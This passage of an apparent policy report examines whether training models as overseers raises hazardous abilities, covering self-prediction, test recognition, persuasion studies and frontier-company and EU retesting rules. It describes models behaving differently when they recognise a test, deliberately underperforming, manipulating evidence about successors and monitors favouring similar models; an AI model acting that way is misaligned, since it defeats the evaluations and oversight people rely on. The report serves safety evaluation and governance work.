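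Testers can do that check quickly by counting malformed calls in both sets of transcripts. If the rates differ, testers can have the scaffold return an error message and allow another try, or briefly fine-tune both models on examples that teach only the call format. They can also run both models under two scaffolds. A difference between the overseer and the starting model that appears under both is much more likely to come from the models. METR found the differences between Vivaria and Inspect on its older task suite. When it ran o3 on the new suite, the time horizons were 116 and 119 minutes.

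## Tests of persuasion and situational awareness

Safety evaluations treat some abilities as hazards in themselves. A persuasive model could manipulate its users or the staff who check its work. A model with strong situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its current situation, could recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Tests of persuasion and situational awareness are harder to interpret in an overseer than tests of programming or planning, because oversight training gives direct practice in some of these abilities. A model that learns to predict another model's behaviour, notice signs of testing in a transcript, or find words that change a model's response is learning skills that appear on lists of hazardous capabilities. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour,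 and they acknowledge this dual use. A model's account of why it refused a harmful request can help an auditor but can also help an attacker write a better-targeted request.

### Sorting tests by their distance from the training

The meaning of a higher score depends on how closely the test resembles what the overseer practised. Testers could therefore group their tests by whether they measure the trained skill, closely related skills or more distant abilities. This grouping is the author's own proposal, not an established standard.

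| Overseer | Trained skill | Close relatives | Distant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator that writes prompts to elicit bad behaviour | Steering the subject model | Steering other models, getting past safeguards | Persuading people, programming |
| Predictor of a subject model's behaviour | Predicting that model | Predicting its own behaviour, recognising tests | Persuading people, planning |
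| Auditor of agents' transcripts | Spotting misconduct in transcripts | Recognising transcripts of tests, knowing what auditors overlook | Persuading people, mathematics |

If an overseer's score rises by 10 points on a test of the skill it was trained in, the rise shows that the training worked and is not spillover. The developer may still need to restrict access to the model, as with an investigator that gets past safeguards. A 10-point rise in a distant ability is strong evidence of spillover, since practice at the trained task can't easily explain it.

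A higher score on a test closely related to the training task is the hardest result to interpret. The overseer may have learned something general, or the test may be the training task in a slightly different form. The control runs described earlier can show whether the oversight content caused the rise, but not how far the new skill extends. Testers can find that out by adding tests that are progressively less similar to the training task.

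An unchanged score also means different things in different groups. If the trained skill didn't improve, unchanged scores elsewhere are little evidence of decoupling, because the overseer learned nothing that could have spilled over. The evidence is much stronger if the trained skill improved a great deal while distant abilities stayed within a narrow margin.

Testers should use the training data to decide which tests measure the trained skill before they see any results. Otherwise they would be tempted to explain away an unwelcome gain by calling it part of that skill.

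### Knowing facts about oneself

Situational awareness needs more than one test because a model may know facts about itself, recognise that a task is a test, or act on such knowledge, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the others.

The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, an early benchmark, divided situational awareness into seven components. In one of its categories, models had to classify short excerpts of text as coming from an evaluation or from ordinary use (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

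Fine-tuning can unintentionally give a model self-knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions research in which models could describe their own tendencies, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being trained to describe them. A model trained for oversight might similarly learn that it is an overseer and what it looks for.

Zeng, Assis and Wang studied a kind of self-knowledge that testers can check. For example, they ask a model whether changing a prompt would change its answer, then run both prompts several times to find out. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to the prompt would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

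Their benchmark has nine such tasks. In others, the model estimates how likely it is to answer correctly, or picks the part of a prompt that most affects its answer. A plain score could mislead, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example:

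skill = model's score − simple rule's score

Zero means that the model did no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

### Whether self-prediction carries over

The team then used reinforcement learning to train three models on self-prediction questions from about 100 public datasets, excluding the benchmark's own sources, and all three models improved.

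| Model | Skill before | Skill after training on all tasks | Share of the rise in plain score due to better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The rest of the rise came from giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read. This change in formatting accounted for more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge for Llama and GPT-OSS. Qwen's gain was very small and came mostly from better predictions.

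Training models on a single task showed how far the skill carried over to other tasks. After Llama was trained to identify the most influential part of a prompt, its skill at choosing the edit most likely to change its answer rose from −0.058 to 0.148. Training it directly on choosing edits raised that skill only to 0.068. When Qwen was trained to recall its own confidence, its skill at estimating how often a given feature would appear in its answers fell from 0.050 to −0.150. Averaged over all nine tasks, every kind of single-task training helped Llama and GPT-OSS, but about half the kinds made no difference to Qwen or harmed its performance.

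One experiment came closer to oversight by training models to predict how a judge would score their conduct in a long conversation, on behaviours such as self-preservation. This training improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the nine benchmark tasks but made Qwen worse.

Training in self-prediction can therefore carry over to other questions about a model's own answers, though unreliably. None of the nine tasks requires a model to know what it is or recognise when it is being tested, so the results don't show whether the training would improve those abilities.

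Self-prediction may not depend on any special access to the model's own workings. After training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted themselves better than the other could. Qwen's skill at predicting its own behaviour was 0.129, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS's skill at predicting its own was 0.125, against 0.085 for Qwen. If much of self-prediction is general knowledge of how language models behave, an overseer trained only on other models could get better at predicting itself. Testers should therefore treat self-prediction as closely related to any training in predicting models.

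### Recognising a test

Li and colleagues give a model a transcript followed by a question, such as whether the conversation was part of a benchmark or came from real use. The transcripts include 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. The model answers up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of questions to which the model answers "evaluation". The team then calculates AUROC, the measure used earlier for the observer, to see how well these scores rank evaluation transcripts above ordinary ones.

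The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. On an older benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, built by Needham and colleagues in 2025, models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

AUROC matters here because oversight training may make a model more likely to label any transcript a test, whether or not it is one. Suppose the starting model labels 80% of evaluations and 30% of ordinary transcripts as tests, while the overseer labels 95% and 60%. The overseer catches more tests, but it also mislabels twice as many ordinary transcripts. If each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of transcript, the AUROC is about 0.83 for the starting model and 0.84 for the overseer. Training has therefore barely improved the model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

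The choice of questions can easily create a false difference between models. When asked about the user's motivation, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests, but it labelled more than 89% as tests when asked where the same transcripts came from. Li and colleagues therefore choose questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions and the rest to score the model. They found that a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 12 models.

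Anyone comparing an overseer with its starting model should follow this practice. Many overseers mainly read transcripts and give verdicts, so the overseer may do better with an awkward question simply because the format is familiar. Both models should also read the same transcripts. Ordinary conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked less like tests to every model that judged them, so if each model read its own transcripts, the comparison would confuse the ability to recognize tests with differences in writing style.

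Small changes will be hard to detect. With 413 and 333 transcripts and an AUROC near 0.80, the standard error is about 0.016, so two independent measurements would have to differ by about 0.044 for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by transcript would lower that threshold.

This method also relies on honest answers, and a model that hid its awareness would score too low. Researchers with access to a model's weights can check directly whether its internal signals distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on these signals in six models and could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. If oversight training raised the score from questions but left the score from internal signals unchanged, the model had most likely become better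 at reporting what it already represented.

### Acting on awareness

A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. Li and colleagues measure only whether models can recognise a test. They call the tendency to think about testing unprompted and act on it a "nascent measurement problem".

Some evidence of situational awareness comes from what models write while they reason. Li and colleagues cite findings by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming. Anthropic saw the rate of such mentions rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also don't show that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers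 altered internal signals linked to test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change.

Testers can look for the same effect in the models' behavior by giving both models matched tasks, some with signs of testing and some without. Suppose the starting model breaks a rule in 8% of the tasks that look like tests and 10% of those that look like ordinary work, while the overseer breaks it in 2% and 10%. Someone who ran only the obvious tests would think the overseer was safer, even though both models break the rule equally often in tasks that look like ordinary work. The gap between the two kinds of task has grown from 2 percentage points to 8, which suggests that the overseer changes its behavior more than the starting model did when it recognizes a test.

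A small gap may mean that the model doesn't act on its awareness, or that it recognized both versions as tests. On several current benchmarks, three leading models labelled transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average, so tasks that researchers invent to look ordinary may not fool a strong overseer. Tasks adapted from real users' work are a safer choice.

A model that recognises a test of conduct may behave better than usual, or worse because its actions have no real effects. If it recognises a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform. If oversight training made the overseer more aware of testing, its other results would be less trustworthy, including those that seemed to show no spillover. It therefore makes sense to measure this awareness early.

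### Measuring changed beliefs and actions

Persuasion tests need people or a substitute for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI models with human experts. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Others chatted with a model about a neutral topic, which showed how much ratings change without any attempt to persuade.

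Compared with the neutral chat, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved them by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

Speed and length explained much of the models' lead. The models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did only as well as debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims predicted almost all of the variation in persuasive effect.

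Training an overseer often changes how much it writes, which can affect its persuasion score. A critic that has learned to give short verdicts might score much lower without having lost any skill at choosing arguments. An overseer that has learned to cite evidence from transcripts might score higher because it makes more claims. Testers should compare the two models both under the same length limit and with no limit, and report how many claims each one makes.

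*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Results depended on the study's design and topic. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages, and people were easier to persuade about health than about politics. The newer result may reflect stronger models, longer conversations or a better prompt. Because design affects the results, testers can't compare an overseer's score in one experiment with its starting model's score in another. They have to assign people at random to one of the two models within the same experiment.

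Participants give up little when they change a rating, so some designs measure actions that cost them money. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the neutral chat, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that effects on beliefs and actions can be uncorrelated, so the two need separate tests.

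Another design uses a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers, who earned rewards for correct answers, towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid human persuaders in both directions, so it raised people's accuracy when arguing for the truth and lowered it when deceiving them. Testing an overseer in both conditions is useful because training that rewards accuracy might strengthen honest persuasion without making the model better at deception.

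The effect of one conversation may also be a poor measure of lasting influence. In the quiz study, the model's persuasiveness faded over repeated interactions. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations and found that the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

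### Post-training and model size

Oversight training could make a model more persuasive even though it leaves the model's size unchanged, because persuasiveness seems to depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They estimate that ten times as much training compute adds 1.59 points of opinion change. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute, which differed only in their later training, were 3.50 points apart.

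On that trend, 3.50 points corresponds to about 160 times as much compute, though uncertainty in the slope gives a range of about 40 to 1,900 times. The comparison shows that later training can have a large effect on persuasion, but not which kind of training has that effect, because OpenAI has not published how it trained either version.

In the same study, researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. They had more success with a critic, a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the critic chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. An 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from about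 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points.

A model that only judges can therefore make another model more persuasive. As with the mathematics verifier described earlier, the two models improve as a pair, and the critic may be no better at persuading anyone itself. The gain also came from practice at predicting people, which most oversight training doesn't provide. An exception would be an overseer trained on human reactions, such as one rewarded when readers find its explanations convincing, because the skill being trained would be close to persuasion.

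The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Testers who find a rise in persuasion should therefore also check the accuracy of the model's claims, because a model that convinces readers with false claims is a worse overseer.

### Steering models and persuading people

An investigator learns to find words that change what a language model does. It is important to know whether this also makes it better at changing what people believe, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

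Training a model to investigate other models may also make it better at persuading people, because both tasks involve guessing how a listener will react and adjusting the approach. Transluce's investigator, for example, worked partly by writing as a believable character. With enough practice at this, a model may learn something about tone and framing that also works on people.

Several differences suggest that an investigator's skill may not carry over to persuading people. An investigator can try thousands of prompts on the same subject model, which retains no memory of earlier attempts, and can be rewarded for tiny changes in probability that wouldn't matter in a conversation with a person. It may also succeed with odd wording that would put a human reader off. In both Hackenburg studies, the number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, and an investigator's reward doesn't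 encourage it to make more of them.

Even between models, such skills don't always carry over. Qwen predicted Llama well in the self-prediction experiments, but in the observer experiment, the larger models predicted Qwen poorly even after learning from examples about it. People differ from language models much more than language models differ from each other, so a large gain in persuading people seems unlikely. But the hazard is serious enough that developers shouldn't rely on that guess.

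To test whether training a model to investigate also makes it more persuasive, an experiment could train one model as an investigator and give a copy of the starting model the same amount of unrelated training. Participants would then discuss the same issues, under the same length limit, with the starting model, the investigator or the copy. Comparing many existing models on both skills would be weaker evidence, since newer and larger models would probably be better at both.

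### Simulated people and refusals

Developers often replace human participants with language models, which are faster and cheaper. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) uses one model as the persuader, a second as the listener and a third as the judge. It measures how often a model attempts persuasion on harmful topics, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A simulated listener is reasonable here because the judge only has to recognise an attempt.

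A simulated listener is much less suitable for measuring success, especially when the persuader is an investigator, because the listener is a language model and investigators are trained to change what language models say. A higher score might only reflect the trained skill, but a reader of the report could mistake it for a gain in persuading people. Testers should group such a test with those closely related to the trained skill and measure human persuasion separately.

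Models are more dependable at narrower tasks. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's counts of factual claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Testers could use such counts as a first check. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of opinion change, so an overseer that made ten more claims per conversation than its starting model would warrant a test with real people. The check can't replace that test, because a model might become more persuasive without making more claims.

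Refusals cause a different error. Suppose the starting model agrees to argue in 60% of conversations and the overseer in 90%, and each moves opinion by 10 points when it argues. Averaged over all conversations, the starting model scores 6 points and the overseer 9. The overseer scores 50% higher only because it agrees to argue more often. Similarly, an overseer that refuses more often than the starting model can look less capable than it is.

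*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures efficacy (whether manipulation works) separately from propensity (whether the model uses manipulative techniques). It covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Testers can reduce refusals by using harmless topics that both of the models being compared will argue about. Dropping the conversations in which a model refused is riskier, because those topics may be the ones on which people are hardest or easiest to persuade.

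A model's willingness to persuade matters as well as its ability, because a model that persuades people unasked could do harm that nobody instructed it to do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out that most studies tell the model to persuade, so researchers know little about the techniques models use unprompted. The natural way to test an overseer is during its ordinary work. Testers could give it some wrong verdicts to explain and measure how often human reviewers accept them, then compare that rate with the rate when the starting model explains the same verdicts.

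### Ethics and cost

Unlike benchmarks, tests on people can leave participants with false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when their conversation partner's claims were inaccurate. Their participants gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved the research, which used ordinary policy questions and a real charity. Testing whether a model can talk someone out of medical treatment would be much harder to justify. The results can also be hazardous, and the team withheld most of its transcripts partly because someone could use them, together with the recorded changes in opinion, to train persuasive models.

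The cost is manageable for a large laboratory. If people's final ratings vary by about 20 points after accounting for their first ratings, testers would need about 1,570 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between an overseer and its starting model. Showing that the two are equivalent within 2 points would take slightly more. The 3,140 conversations would cost about £12,500 in participants' pay, before staff and platform fees, if each session lasted 20 minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid.

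A small independent group could not afford a study with people for every version of a model. It could instead count claims and test willingness with simulated listeners on each version, and pay for a study only when those checks show a change or before it releases the model.

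## When developers and regulators require a retrained model to be tested again

Developers have to run the tests described so far only if a company policy or a law requires it. These rules usually set triggers, which are events or measurements that oblige a developer to assess a model again. A trigger may be an amount of training compute, a period of time, a rise in measured performance or a release to the public. Training an existing model to be an overseer takes little compute and may never lead to a release, so it may not set off triggers that a new chatbot with the same abilities would.

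### From numerical triggers to judgement

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The early versions set numerical triggers, mostly in "effective compute". A fourfold rise in effective compute is an improvement as large as a developer would get from four times the training compute, so the unit resembles the compute-equivalent gain described earlier. The three largest developers have since moved away from these numbers:

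| Company | Early trigger | Trigger in the 2025 or 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three (later six) months of accumulated fine-tuning | A report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when a released model is significantly more capable or an internal one significantly riskier |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic advance | External release of a frontier model, an agent that substantially advances the frontier, a significant change in deployment, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
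| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | First external release, then any later version whose gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks |

Under Anthropic's old rule, an overseer could have improved a good deal without triggering a full assessment. Version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, counted fine-tuning in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for its effect. A six-week oversight run would have led to a full assessment only if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, or if the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one. Based on estimates for three Llama families, such an increase corresponds to a rise of 0.17 to 0.28 in the capability score used by Ho and colleagues, which is between a fifth and a third of the distance from GPT-4o to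 GPT-5.

The testing schedule also caused problems. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests under its first policy finished three days late, and that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several answers. The company doubled the interval between rounds to six months because the quarterly deadline had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

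Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it analyses a newly released model separately if it judges that model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly.

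OpenAI set out its current triggers in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company planned automated tests that it could run often for models it updates without retraining from scratch. These triggers may change because OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

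Google DeepMind comes closest to retesting a model simply because it has been trained further. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff examine various checkpoints for a "material capability change" when a post-training run ends. They consider the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run light versions of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. A full assessment follows if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting its risks. Oversight training is a form of post-training, so this procedure suits it well. But staff would have to look at each benchmark separately to notice a narrow gain, such as one in reading code.

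None of these policies attaches a number to "significantly", "material" or "unexpectedly large". The company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's version for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Well-informed people can also disagree about the same models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with extensive access to non-public data agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

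Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also hard to apply to a single overseer because it depends on the pace of the whole company's research, which no test of one overseer could establish. The company can consider the threshold crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it.

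### An overseer used only inside the company

Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. The rule covers, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A monitor trained from a released Claude model would normally fall outside the rule if its abilities had hardly changed.

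A retrained overseer's role could also be a reason to test it again. Anthropic's description of high-stakes misalignment covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for subterfuge. One worry is that such a system could manipulate the evidence used to assess the safety of its successors, and an overseer may produce that evidence. But if a general Claude model already did the same monitoring, the company could reasonably conclude that the specialised overseer added little risk.

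Anthropic's reports can also lag behind changes to its models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier, but the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports came six months apart, an overseer that started work the day after the date covered by one report might not appear in a report for about seven months.

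Google DeepMind ties its full assessment to external release, and for misuse risks it requires no deployment safeguards for internal use. It is stricter about misalignment and automated research. Once a model reaches the relevant threshold, it needs advance approval for any "high-risk internal deployment", such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. Using a model to monitor the company's own agents resembles building security infrastructure, although the framework doesn't mention overseers.

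Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a monitor trained from Gemini would count as another version of Gemini. The framework applies to models whose general abilities are near or above those of Google's other models, so it would not cover a small overseer, though the company may choose to check it anyway.

Google DeepMind carries out periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. These assessments take account of high-risk internal use. Training a model to recognise tests or predict other models could bring it to this threshold without changing its programming or planning skills.

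OpenAI covers internal agents only if they substantially advance the frontier, so a monitor that reads a transcript and returns a probability would probably be exempt. However, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. An overseer trained from a Critical model would need safeguards from the start if it kept that capability.

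AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but called the safeguards underspecified. OpenAI has since focused more on the period before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and described more urgent work on safeguards at every stage of training.

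### The EU's one-third rule

EU law places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so it matters whether someone who retrains another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission answered that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares amounts of compute:

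compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3

Suppose an independent group starts with a model of 30 billion parameters that its developer trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. The original training therefore took about 6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion = 5.4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

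| Oversight training | Calculations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50,000 critiques of 1,000 tokens each | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| Training on a trillion tokens of oversight records | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3.3% |
| Amount needed to reach the threshold | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |

The trillion-token run is as large as the corpus Transluce proposed in July 2026 and uses a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The group would have to train on ten trillion tokens to count as a provider under the indicative test.

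The calculation does not measure what the model can do after training. If the trillion-token run doubled the overseer's success rate on programming tasks, its share would still be 3.3%. The run in the critique row is about the size of the *Critique Fine-Tuning* experiment, in which 50,000 examples raised a small model's average mathematics score by 19 points. A regulator who relied only on the ratio would have no reason to examine either model. The Commission calls the test indicative, which leaves room to consider a large gain in capability if someone has measured it.

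The same run can exceed the threshold if the group neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, because the Commission then substitutes a fixed amount. For a model without systemic risk, that amount is a third of 10²³ calculations, and the trillion-token run uses more than five times as much. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, far more than the run uses.

A developer who becomes a provider may still not have to test for dangerous abilities. The duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risks applies to the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

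The one-third rule doesn't apply when a developer retrains its own model, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the original model's life. Any duty to manage systemic risk continues. The recitals of the AI Act exempt a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exemption may not cover a model that monitors a public chatbot, since the monitoring could well be essential to that service. The recitals add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

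### Models judged similar to ones already assessed

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, to show that they comply with the law. A company that signs its safety chapter publishes a summary of its approach, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The code lets signatories do less work, for example by skipping independent external evaluation, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. For each systemic risk, the signatory has to show three things:

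- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies, tools, access or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

This approach suits an overseer much better than a compute ratio does. The benchmark condition is meant to detect gains, whereas Chen and colleagues at Anthropic checked only for losses. The condition also resembles an equivalence test, so a company would need large benchmarks to meet it convincingly.

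The last condition covers more than test scores. Suppose a company trains a monitor from an assessed chatbot and gives it permission to read private transcripts and halt other agents. The monitor might score the same as the chatbot on every benchmark, but the company would still have to explain why the new access doesn't raise the risk. For many overseers, I expect this condition to be harder to meet than the one about benchmarks.

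### What companies publish about monitors and updated models

Companies that use AI to monitor their other models have reason to publish how well the monitoring works. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes evaluations of the automated monitoring of internal use. Such evaluations usually measure how much misconduct a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. Even excellent results would not show whether the model behind the monitor had become better at programming or persuasion. The researchers who trained the Qwen observer did publish general scores from before and after training, but only for the assistant role.

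Comparisons between successive versions of a general model are a useful precedent. In August 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4, met neither condition for a full assessment under its policy at the time, but ran automated tests anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

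The developer of an overseer could make a similar promise, using the starting model as the reference. The comparison would be of little use without good elicitation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required tests on models without safety training that might hide an ability. It also required at least basic fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Version 3.4 has no comparable list, although Anthropic still promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Google DeepMind seeks to test models with suitable scaffolds and enough computation at test time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted seven company policies that addressed elicitation and nine that addressed how often to test.

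The fine-tuning step is especially important for overseers, because a company that skipped it could report in good faith that its monitor was less capable than the chatbot it came from, when the monitor could still use tools but no longer did so by default.

### Light or full testing

Cost is the usual argument for light testing, and the strength of that argument depends heavily on the size of the training run. Asking a 30-billion-parameter model the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with 2,000 tokens per answer, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, and testing both the overseer and its starting model takes twice that. That total is about a third of the compute for the small critique run in the table, but less than 0.002% of the compute for the trillion-token run. Automated tests on every version are therefore affordable for a laboratory that can pay for the larger run.

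Full assessments require much more work, mainly from skilled people. They may include long agentic tasks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and experiments with human participants. A laboratory that trains a new monitor every week can't do all of this for each one, and Anthropic's experience with quarterly deadlines suggests that trying would reduce the quality of the tests. Small independent groups would have the most difficulty.

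Light testing is also easier to justify when a model is small and few people can use it. An 8-billion-parameter explainer whose starting model is far below every dangerous-capability threshold would need a very large gain to reach one. If only a dozen employees can send it prompts, there is also little chance that a criminal will misuse it. The case for light testing is weaker when a company trains a monitor from its strongest model, because the monitor starts near the thresholds and a modest gain may push it past one.

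Restricted access does much less to reduce the risk from the overseer itself, because its errors can affect every system that depends on its verdicts. A monitor may read every transcript that a company's agents produce, and its verdicts may decide which models the company releases. The company built the monitor because people can't read everything, so few people could notice if it learned to recognise tests or to favour models like itself.

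People can also reuse a model's weights for purposes the developer didn't test. A team might turn a good monitor into a coding agent, or train it further. A light test at the end of oversight training could miss a head start in later training, like the one Duo and colleagues' judge had. Publishing the weights makes reuse almost certain, and a developer can't take them back if a later test finds a problem.

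A sensible compromise is to run light tests on every version, reporting results for each ability, and to decide when a full assessment is needed by looking at what the overseer can do and what people let it do. A developer would carry out the full assessment if any listed ability rose by more than a margin fixed in advance, if the overseer gained the power to block other systems or approve their release, or before anyone reused or published the weights. None of these conditions depends on how much compute the training used, so an overseer trained for a few hundred dollars could meet all of them, while one trained on a trillion tokens might need only the light tests.
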